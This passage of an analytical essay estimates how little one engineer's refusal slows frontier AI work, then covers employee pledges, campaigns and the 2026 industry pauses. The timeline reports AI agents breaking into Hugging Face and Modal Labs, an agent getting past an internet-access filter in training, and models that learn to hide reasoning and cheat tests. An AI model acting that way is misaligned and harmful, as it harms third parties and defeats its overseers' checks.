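He also warns that little is known about these elasticities in any particular industry. He expects a refusal to change the number of jobs by almost nothing where the number of places is fixed, and by less than half a job where workers can easily move between industries. For very specialised posts, he drops the model and puts the effect close to one job. His example is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that struggled to find people who met its criteria.

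Frontier companies probably have jobs of all these kinds. A graduate programme with a set number of places is close to the first kind, because if one applicant declines, the next gets the place and the company loses only the difference in quality between them. An engineer who knows how to keep a training run going on a very large cluster of chips is closer to GiveWell's case.

### From jobs to minutes

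Estimating how far a change in jobs would delay or speed up AI development requires more assumptions, and the numbers in this example are all assumed. I assume that frontier companies employ 5,000 researchers, a bit less than half the staff that Glass.ai counted at four of them. I also assume that 1% fewer researchers would slow progress by 0.3% (an elasticity of progress to research labour of 0.3).

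One researcher is 0.02% of 5,000. Losing one average researcher completely would slow progress by 0.006%, or about 32 minutes over a year. If a researcher refuses only part of the job, the delay shrinks in proportion.

| Assumed labour market | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Jobs lost per refusal | Delay to a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of places | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
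| Skills that many people have | 3 | 0.5 | 1/7 | 4.5 minutes |
| Both sides equally responsive | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 16 minutes |
| Scarce specialists | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 | 21 minutes |
| Nobody else will do it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 32 minutes |

In the market for scarce specialists, a refusal by a researcher worth 100 average ones would delay a year's progress by about 35 hours, and refusals by 500 average researchers would delay it by about 7 days. The 35-hour estimate is probably too low because it is based on the market replacing a third of the top researcher's ability. If the market supplied only one average person, as it might, the delay would be about 52 hours.

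The stakes are high enough for even a 21-minute delay to matter. If each extra week of preparation lowered the chance of extinction by 0.02 percentage points, 21 minutes would lower it by about 0.00004 points. With 8 billion people alive, that means roughly 3,300 fewer expected deaths. But if advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, a 21-minute delay would result in about 800 more deaths. An engineer therefore has to decide whether delay is good before considering its length.

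The LessWrong reader who imagined an engineer's work raising the odds of a good outcome by a hundredth of a percentage point was describing an effect about 240 times as large as the delay's 0.00004 points. Both figures are guesses, but if they are even roughly right, the quality of a person's safety work matters far more than whether the company has one engineer fewer.

### What the model leaves out

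The estimate leaves out several factors that make the true delay shorter. One is that researchers duplicate one another's work, so twice as many people make less than twice as much progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI research, includes a term for this effect, which economists call "stepping on toes". If duplication halved the effect of research effort, the 21-minute delay would fall to about 10 minutes.

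The 21-minute estimate may also be too high because progress comes from training models on more chips each year as well as from better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, while the compute used for training grows four- or fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then account for about two fifths of the combined growth. If researchers affect only algorithms, the 21 minutes falls to about 9. Engineers who build data centres or speed up training runs also affect the growth in compute, so the reduction wouldn't fully apply to them.

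The field is also growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year in 2023–2025. If the workforce doubled every year and one average person stayed out for good, the delay would be 21 minutes in the first year, about 10 in the second and 5 in the third, and the total would never reach 42 minutes. If nobody makes a discovery this year, someone could still make it next year, so the field may catch up.

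The model also leaves out other things that could make the delay longer. It treats people as interchangeable, but a whole training run can wait while one engineer looks for a fault. It doesn't count what people learn from a good colleague. And a single idea can be worth much more than an average year's work. For instance, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found a way to cut the training time of language models by 1%, which would save a day in a 100-day run. An engineer who found the same improvement would have sped up AI development by far more than 21 minutes, at least until somebody else found it.

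A delay today doesn't necessarily get longer if AI systems speed up later research. A project delayed by 21 minutes can reach every later stage 21 minutes late, even as it accelerates. But more progress happens in 21 minutes when research is faster, so the same delay may be more valuable later.

The model also treats each refusal as a separate decision. It leaves out employees' bargaining power as a group and any effect one person's refusal has on what others decide.

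### Whether chips can replace researchers

The 0.3 comes from company budgets. A company that spends well will shift money between staff and chips until an extra dollar adds the same progress on either. If staff take 30% of the budget, hiring 1% more people costs 0.3% of the budget and adds about 0.3% to the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use spending shares to estimate elasticities. If companies misjudge what helps, the shares reflect managers' beliefs rather than the true elasticities.

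*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four large models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, with equity included, and 21% to 33% without it. In the market for scarce specialists, a refusal would cause a delay of about 15 minutes if the staff share is 21%, and about 34 minutes if it is 49%. According to the study, these shares should not be applied to later models.

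That warning looks sensible, because spending on chips has grown a great deal. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply that it spends about $13 billion a year on compute that doesn't serve paying customers. If most of that goes to research, and the company employs 1,500 researchers at $1 million each (both invented figures), staff would account for only about a tenth of research costs. An elasticity of 0.1 would reduce the 21 minutes to 7.

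Budgets show how much a small change matters, but not what happens when the mix of people and chips changes a lot. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace people with chips, or chips with people. They gathered estimates of staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and checked whether companies used more compute per employee when wages rose relative to chip prices.

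The two estimates of how easily compute can replace people point to opposite conclusions. For raw compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, meaning that a 10% rise in wages relative to chip prices went with about 28% more compute per employee. This would make chips a good substitute for people. The second estimate instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, which get more expensive as the models grow. It was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zero would mean that people and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses.

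If that second answer is right, the effect of a refusal depends on whether the team is short of researchers or chips. When one person leaves, a team with 20 researchers and enough chips for 10 experiments loses no output, while a team with 10 researchers and enough chips for 20 experiments loses a tenth. In the pace example, a refusal that removed two thirds of a job would cause no delay if chips were short and a delay of about 70 minutes if researchers were short.

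Both answers are possible explanations for why wages fell as a share of research costs in Whitfill and Wu's data. Under both, one more person had come to matter less, though for different reasons. But companies kept hiring, so their managers evidently thought more people would still help.

None of this is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations. They had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, and they call this their coarsest variable. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The definitions may differ, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about research compute, which is the most important number here.

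### When AI does part of the research

Companies report that AI now does much of their research work, and Cunningham and colleagues collected several of the 2026 figures. Anthropic's engineers estimated that using Claude made them about four times as fast. A METR survey of technical workers found a speed-up of 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

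People overestimate how much their tools help them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. OpenAI doesn't give a starting point for its figure, so it could mean growth from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Even a fourfold gain for engineers wouldn't make research four times faster, because experiments still need chips. If labour has a weight of 0.3 and the supply of chips stays the same, research would be about 1.5 times as fast.

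A speed-up like this doesn't by itself make an engineer easier to replace. If AI makes all 5,000 researchers four times as productive, each still contributes one part in 5,000, and a refusal causes the same delay as before. Each person's share of the work shrinks when AI acts as an extra researcher. If agents did as much work as another 5,000 people, the delay would fall from 21 minutes to about 10.

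*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason why some engineers could matter more as AI automates research. In its model, research consists of many necessary tasks, some of which only people can do. As AI takes over the rest, the human tasks can hold up everything else. For example, if coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the other half, done by people, grows from 50% to about 91% of the total time. Someone good at choosing experiments would then matter more than before, while someone who mainly writes code would matter less.

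AI is also getting better at making research decisions. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. A graduate who refuses a coding job this year probably has less effect on the pace than one who refused the same job in 2023. For the most experienced researchers, it is hard to say whether the effect has grown or shrunk.

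### How much a star is worth

Pay gives some support to the assumption that one researcher can be worth 100 others. Lazzaro (2024) reported in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that packages for experienced AI researchers and engineers were as high as $10 million. That is about 34 times the $295,000 salary, excluding equity, that OpenAI offered early-career researchers. A researcher worth 34 average ones would delay a year's progress by about 12 hours. But a company might also pay that much to keep someone away from a rival, which helps the company without speeding up the field.

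Studies of other sciences give a better idea of what happens when a field loses an important person. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared the scientists' co-authors with similar researchers whose famous collaborators had lived. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover.

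The average star had 47 co-authors, so their combined loss was equivalent to two to four of them no longer publishing, in addition to the loss of the star's own work. The loss was greater for co-authors who worked on topics similar to the star's, but not for co-authors of stars with good connections to funders. Azoulay and colleagues therefore concluded that the stars had been an irreplaceable source of ideas.

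Their deaths also made room for other researchers. Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) describes a later study in which Azoulay and other co-authors examined the stars' research fields. After a star died, the star's collaborators published much less in the field, but everyone else published 8% more on average. The new articles were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many were by researchers new to the field. A company that loses a famous researcher may likewise give that person's chips to someone with a different and possibly better idea.

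*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how losing scientists and losing buildings affected research output. Nazi Germany dismissed many of its scientists, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. Losing 10% of the scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output usually varies), and the damage lasted, whereas losing 10% of the buildings reduced it by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect faded. Waldinger also found that dismissing a star scientist did much more harm than the average dismissal.

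German universities are a poor guide to AI companies, even though this evidence seems to show that people matter more than equipment. According to an LSE Blogs article summarising the research, science now depends much more on expensive equipment. AI companies can also replace people more easily than those universities could, because they can recruit from most of the world.

The results are also mixed. According to Clarivate, an earlier study by Waldinger found no effect of losing local colleagues on how much established scholars published, but young scientists did suffer. If AI companies are similar, a senior researcher's departure may do most of its damage through the people they would have trained.

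All of these studies cover people who were already working, usually with decades of experience. A graduate who turns down an offer has no co-authors at the company and hasn't trained anyone there. The research supports the idea that a few departures matter a great deal, but it gives a first-year engineer no reason to expect theirs to be among them.

### Who takes the work that others refuse

Refusals can make a job more expensive to fill. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, used surveys, administrative data and laboratory experiments to study jobs that people consider immoral. These jobs paid more both in the administrative data and in the experiments, where the researchers could test cause and effect.

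This fits the supply and demand model, in which employers can replace people who refuse but have to pay more. The extra cost may matter little to an AI company. With *S* = 0.5 and *D* = 1, 500 refusals in a field of 5,000 would raise pay by about 7%. If staff pay makes up 30% of research costs, those costs would rise by about 2%.

High salaries at AI companies don't prove that people find the work immoral. The companies have plenty of money and compete for rare skills, and many of their employees think the work does good. The experiments show that moral objections can raise pay, but not how much they add to a particular salary.

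More troublingly, people in the laboratory who were more willing to act immorally were also more likely to end up in immoral work. When they registered the study, Brun, Schneider and Weber (2020) noted that this could be bad for society if the jobs can cause harm. The result gives some support to the worry that less concerned people would replace those who refuse or leave, an effect the pace model leaves out. The participants weren't AI engineers, though, and somebody can be relaxed about AI because they think the risk is low rather than because they don't care.

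Schneider and colleagues also found that people seemed to avoid immoral work mainly because they didn't want to be involved in it, and less because of its consequences. If engineers are similar, telling them that their refusal delays AI by only 21 minutes may not change many of their decisions.

### Answering for one's own part

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up the attempt, he left. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. There is no sign that his departure delayed the first bomb test, which took place in July 1945.

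Rotblat's experience is what the pace model would predict for a capable scientist who wasn't indispensable. But one case can't establish a rule, and he left a secret wartime project that employed thousands of others. He achieved more after leaving, when he helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the Conferences.

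Rotblat noticed when his reason for joining stopped being true. An engineer who joins an AI company because a less careful rival might otherwise win also has a reason that could stop being true.

His choice also makes sense to people who think they are responsible for what they do, whether or not it changes the outcome. In 80,000 Hours' 2015 post, Todd gives the example of a hitman about to shoot someone. Most moral theories that look beyond consequences say it would still be wrong for another person to shoot the victim first, even though the victim would die either way.

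This argument is less useful when the replacement would do the work more recklessly. In Todd's example, the victim dies in the same way whoever fires. A worried engineer with a job offer may instead have to choose between doing a smaller harm and leaving someone else to do a larger one.

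## Whether employees together can slow companies that compete

A company that can replace one engineer who turns down a job still can't replace half of its researchers in a week. Employees who act together could therefore delay a training run by much more than the few minutes that one refusal would. But rival companies would keep training and might take the lead.

### What a company loses by slowing alone

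A frontier company needs customers, investors, chips and scarce researchers, and these are easier to get when its models are among the best. If it stops training for six months, customers can switch to a better model, and researchers who want to work on the newest systems can leave. Rivals and governments may also listen less to its views on safety. Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about the company.

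Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle from game theory. Two players would both do better if both cooperated, but whatever one does, the other gains by cheating, so both cheat. Similarly, two AI companies might both prefer a slower race, but each would rather keep going while the other slows down.

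Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and whose family has a large stake in it, disagrees. In July 2025 he told Wiblin that too many companies don't want to slow down at all, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind taking them. He expects that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would think "This is awesome!" because they would have a better chance of winning and people who wanted to work at the frontier would have one fewer employer to choose from. Progress would slow a little because some people would stop doing capabilities research. Karnofsky would welcome that by itself, but he thinks losing safety-minded people from the frontier would outweigh it.

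He agrees that racing would be wrong if everyone else would stop once people like him did, and compares that situation to littering. So his disagreement with critics is mostly about what other companies want. An agreement could let them slow down if they secretly want to, but if they want to win no matter what, they won't sign one or will break it.

Anthropic's rules moved towards Karnofsky's view. Its original scaling policy promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. The company dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change follows from the belief that a pause by one company mostly helps less careful ones. But employees can no longer hold Anthropic to the old promise and ask why training is continuing, even if they joined because of it.

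By November 2026, a leading AI company had little room to pause alone without falling behind. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and was three points behind on another. Dario Amodei says leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A six-week pause would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

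Some critics think that a company could do more good by shutting down than by defending its lead. If a firm worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it couldn't make its product safe, governments would find the danger much harder to dismiss. Rivals could no longer claim that nobody else would stop. The company could also keep its staff and spend its remaining money on safety research.

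The public might dismiss a shutdown as a loss-making business looking for a noble excuse. That would be harder to believe of Anthropic, which *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes as winning the race after two profitable quarters in a row. A shutdown there would probably be a very credible warning, but it would slow rivals only if somebody acted on it. Nobody knows whether governments would, and the company would have to give up its influence before finding out.

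### Why scarce staff might have power

Managers can more easily ignore protesters they can replace. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written early in Donald Trump's second term, argues that AI companies can't replace theirs. It cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. Standout researchers were earning $5 million or more a year, and training more takes years.

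The author also thinks employees may care more about the risks than executives do, because they hear more criticism and have less at stake in being right. He suggests they could demand a seat on the company's board or a works council (an elected group of employees that managers must consult). He accepts that no single employee can stop a release, that executives control the budget, and that others will replace people who resign.

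He is a venture capitalist who invests in AI, so he knows the industry but isn't a neutral observer. His evidence is mostly anecdotes and private conversations. More importantly, he reassures employees that sharing power with them can make a company faster. If so, works councils might give staff more say without slowing the company down, since many of them also want to move quickly.

Scarcity also protects some employees much more than others. If the few people who can keep a huge training run going walked out, the run might stop the same day, while a walkout by first-year product engineers would be an inconvenience. The more research AI agents can do, the longer a company can manage without its employees.

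### A pledge that binds only if enough others sign

Many employees might be willing to stop work if enough colleagues joined them, but each has reason to fear being the only one. One way around this is an assurance contract, a pledge that binds each signer only if enough others sign, much as a crowdfunding site charges backers only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose a company has 100 key researchers and would delay a dangerous training run if 60 of them stopped work together. If 60 stop, they all keep their jobs, and each values the delay at $100,000. If fewer stop, there is no delay, and each person who stopped loses $300,000 in unvested shares.

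Without a contract, a researcher has to guess whether enough others will join. If *p* is the chance that they will, stopping is worthwhile only if *p* × $100,000 is more than (1 − *p*) × $300,000, which means *p* has to be above 75%. With a contract that takes effect at 60 signatures, a researcher who signs loses nothing if only 59 people sign, so signing is worthwhile even if success is unlikely.

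A pledge like this works only if managers can't punish the people who signed it if it fails. A lawyer could hold the names and release them only once 60 people had signed. In the United States, labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it may not protect a walkout over what a company builds.

The pledge also fails if enough researchers expect 60 colleagues to sign and decide they can get the delay without taking any risk themselves. Signers might also change their minds when they are due to stop work. They could put down a deposit that they lose if they keep working, though many people who would sign a letter would not pay a deposit.

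A contract at one company also does nothing to slow its competitors. One Anthropic employee who does capabilities research has written that they would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at rival companies felt the same way, but they don't think such groups exist. A contract could meet this condition by taking effect only when, say, 60% of key researchers at each of three companies had signed.

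A pledge wouldn't need to include every AI company to slow the frontier, because the companies outside it would need time to catch up. If Amodei's estimate is right, a pledge that covered all the leading American companies could slow progress for roughly 6 to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up. The delay might be longer if Chinese companies rely on copying American models, and shorter if the engineers who stopped work took jobs with companies outside the pledge.

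Signers would also need to agree on what "slowing down" means. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and proposed using this improvement to measure pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. A pledge could limit how fast it falls. But much recent progress comes from training done after pretraining, and perplexity could miss that progress.

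### What employee campaigns have achieved

The best-known success came at Google in 2018. The company was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

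The signers were less than 5% of the company's staff of about 85,000, so a small minority can be enough. But they were asking Google to give up a contract reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, although Google hoped for much more military business. Maven continued, and Palantir, a data company that works closely with the military, took over much of the work. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven's software. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025.

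OpenAI's staff won a much bigger fight in November 2023. After the board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The threat by OpenAI's staff to leave for Microsoft shows how much power employees of an AI company can have when nearly all of them agree. But it is little evidence that they would use that power to slow down. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they were threatening to do the same work somewhere else. They also owned shares, and a planned sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion was in doubt until Altman came back. They never stopped working, so nobody had to replace them. They would have stood to lose far more if they had threatened to stop AI research altogether,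 and that threat would have worried Microsoft instead of helping it.

Employees of different companies have also tried to support one another. In early 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging limits on military AI after Anthropic refused the US government's terms. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they said the government was trying to make each company fear the others would give in, and that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". An assurance contract is meant to solve the same problem of not knowing what others will do. But OpenAI and Google were reportedly already negotiating to take the work Anthropic had turned down.

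### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The largest joint effort by AI employees so far is the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by the time Willison wrote about it in August. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research.

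They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Some of them wanted to, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that there had to be a plan for it. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this modest request was right because it attracted so many people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence research to stop, thought the wording played down the danger. He complained that if experts disagreed like this about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it immediately.

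In a 2025 debate about whether staff should publicly call for an industry-wide halt, a safety researcher at a frontier company said he would be shocked if more than 50 did. Over 1,300 people later signed a weaker statement. Their signatures show that many employees want the option of slowing down, but not how many would give up pay or shares to get it.

Zvi reprints a count of how many staff had signed at each company by the evening of 28 July.

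| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The true shares may be higher, since LinkedIn's counts can include people who don't work on AI. Glass.ai found only about 11,000 staff at these three companies and Elon Musk's xAI, which would put the total share near 10%. That is still far below the share at OpenAI in 2023, when more than 90% of staff threatened to leave. xAI was missing. Any pledge that needed large numbers at every leading company would have failed.

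Senior people were much better represented. Amodei signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. The letter was therefore a joint request from employees and executives, not a protest against management. They were asking the government to solve a problem that they said no company could solve alone.

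The letter made the subject respectable and gave it a name, which Amodei used in the title of his September essay. But nobody stopped work, and four months later Congress still hadn't passed a law creating the tools the signers wanted.

### Two times scientists refused together

Biologists have paused a line of research before. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules. The rules matched precautions to the danger of each experiment and still barred the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following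 years, when the feared harm didn't appear.

The scientists behind the moratorium had several advantages that AI employees lack. The moratorium covered a few kinds of experiment, in a young field where the leading researchers knew one another. Most of them worked at universities and depended on public grants, so funders could later enforce the rules. Little money was at stake. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in the 1970s could speak freely because most worked for public institutions, whereas many now worked for companies that put commercial interests first.

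In the 1980s, many physicists opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for a system to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. The government had more money than they did and was competing with the Soviet Union. Critics thought the system wouldn't work and would provoke an arms race. By May 1986, about 6,500 scientists and engineers had pledged not to seek or accept money from the programme, including more than half of the professors in the 20 leading American physics departments.

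The programme went ahead without them. It had plenty of other applicants, and weapons laboratories and defence companies did much of the work. Congress repeatedly gave it less money than Reagan asked for, and the government ended it in its original form in 1993. The boycott may have helped by showing Congress how many experts had doubts. A 1987 American Physical Society study probably helped too, by concluding that it would take at least a decade of research to find out whether the proposed laser and particle-beam weapons could work. But the end of the Cold War was surely a bigger reason.

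The physicists who refused were mostly at universities, so the programme could do without them. Engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic are already doing the work, so their employers would notice a boycott much sooner. But it would probably end when rivals began to pull ahead, unless the engineers had something like the biologists' agreement on what to stop and when to start again.

### How AI development slowed in 2026

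AI companies sped up early in the year, but a series of alarming discoveries then led executives to talk about slowing down. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In June, according to Axios, it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. Tech Trenches argued that this meant little, because Anthropic had offered to slow down only if every rival did, and at least one never would.

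The US government intervened that summer in a less orderly way. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and limit who could use each version.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs. The employees' letter came out a week later. Altman said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also had incidents, and announced in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

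In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning about the AI race. Jan Leike had said something similar about OpenAI in 2024, but his post got 6.1 million views, while Coxon's got more than 100 million within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks timing explains much of the difference, because most Americans had by then turned against new data centres. People may also have taken Coxon's post more seriously because so many others were sharing it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours.

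Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a more capable swarm of agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety promises.
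2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked. They would need government help, because some agreements between competitors may be illegal.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

He promised that Anthropic would take the first step alone. He didn't propose to halt training, and said progress would "still seem fast". He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models are much more useful to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

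Altman agreed within hours and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk also supported Amodei. These responses count against Karnofsky's claim that rivals would simply celebrate, although nobody had yet given up a lead. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

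Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook", though the two countries later set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September the leading companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary promise to police themselves.

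By then OpenAI had paused training again. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got past a filter on its internet access during a training run on 20 September, and that the company then stopped most work with its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month, but by 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

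*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who worried about how fast AI was outgrowing human control. Some wanted to stop training new models entirely, while others thought the problems could be fixed, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The sources were especially worried that models were learning to hide their reasoning and cheat on the tests used to train them.

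Six days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a law based on five principles, including independent audits and speed limits on AI that builds its successors. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make future models more capable, but safety research would be exempt from the wait. He wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, which is longer than the 48 days between Anthropic's releases of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

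On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), reprinted from Axios, pointed out that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

Most of the interruptions in 2026 were short, and none of them stopped a whole company.

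| What stopped | How long | What resumed or continued |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Several weeks | Anthropic restored access |
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | The largest run began after 28 August |
| Anthropic's riskier training | Several weeks | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
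| OpenAI's work with its most capable models, from late September | No end date given | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and continued other research |

### What each group probably caused

The incidents are the most likely cause of OpenAI's pauses. Altman said so about the first pause, and the second came within days of another agent escaping its limits. OpenAI's engineers might have wanted to stop anyway, but a company whose agents have just attacked another business has legal, commercial and political reasons to stop training until it knows what went wrong. The incidents were also one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down.

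Amodei says that Anthropic delayed pretraining because it wanted to meet a higher standard before going further, and that no incident, or credible fear of one, led to the delay. This looks like a decision by executives, who had the authority to make it and knew they might lose part of their lead.

Axios's November report of employees' warnings can't have caused Anthropic to delay its new model. Amodei announced the delay six days after the report, but Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Staff may have argued for it privately before then. Anthropic employs many people who think AI could kill everyone, and an executive who ignored them would risk losing them. There is no public evidence of how much staff influenced the decision.

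Coxon's effect on Amodei's first essay is similarly hard to judge. The essay appeared only days after Coxon's post, but Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The July letter had raised pacing before that. Coxon probably made the public and politicians more receptive and may have affected when Amodei published, but he is much less likely to have given Amodei the idea.

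Employees may have had more influence on politicians than on training schedules. After the November warnings, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the staff, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Both are Democrats, and their party had just won the midterm elections. If Congress passes a law, the letter, the resignations and the leaks will probably deserve some credit.

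Executives made the promises on evaluators and created most of the pressure on rivals to match them. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A graduate with several offers can therefore have a small influence without giving anything up. But this works only for practices that other companies can adopt without falling behind, which rules out a long pause.

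Government action caused the clearest interruption to products already on sale, when Anthropic had to suspend its models in the summer. No employee campaign has done anything comparable. But the government acted over export controls and the abilities of particular models, not to slow research. Its refusal to do more also limited what the companies could achieve, because only a law can bind a company that doesn't want to slow down.

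### Who can tell whether a company has slowed

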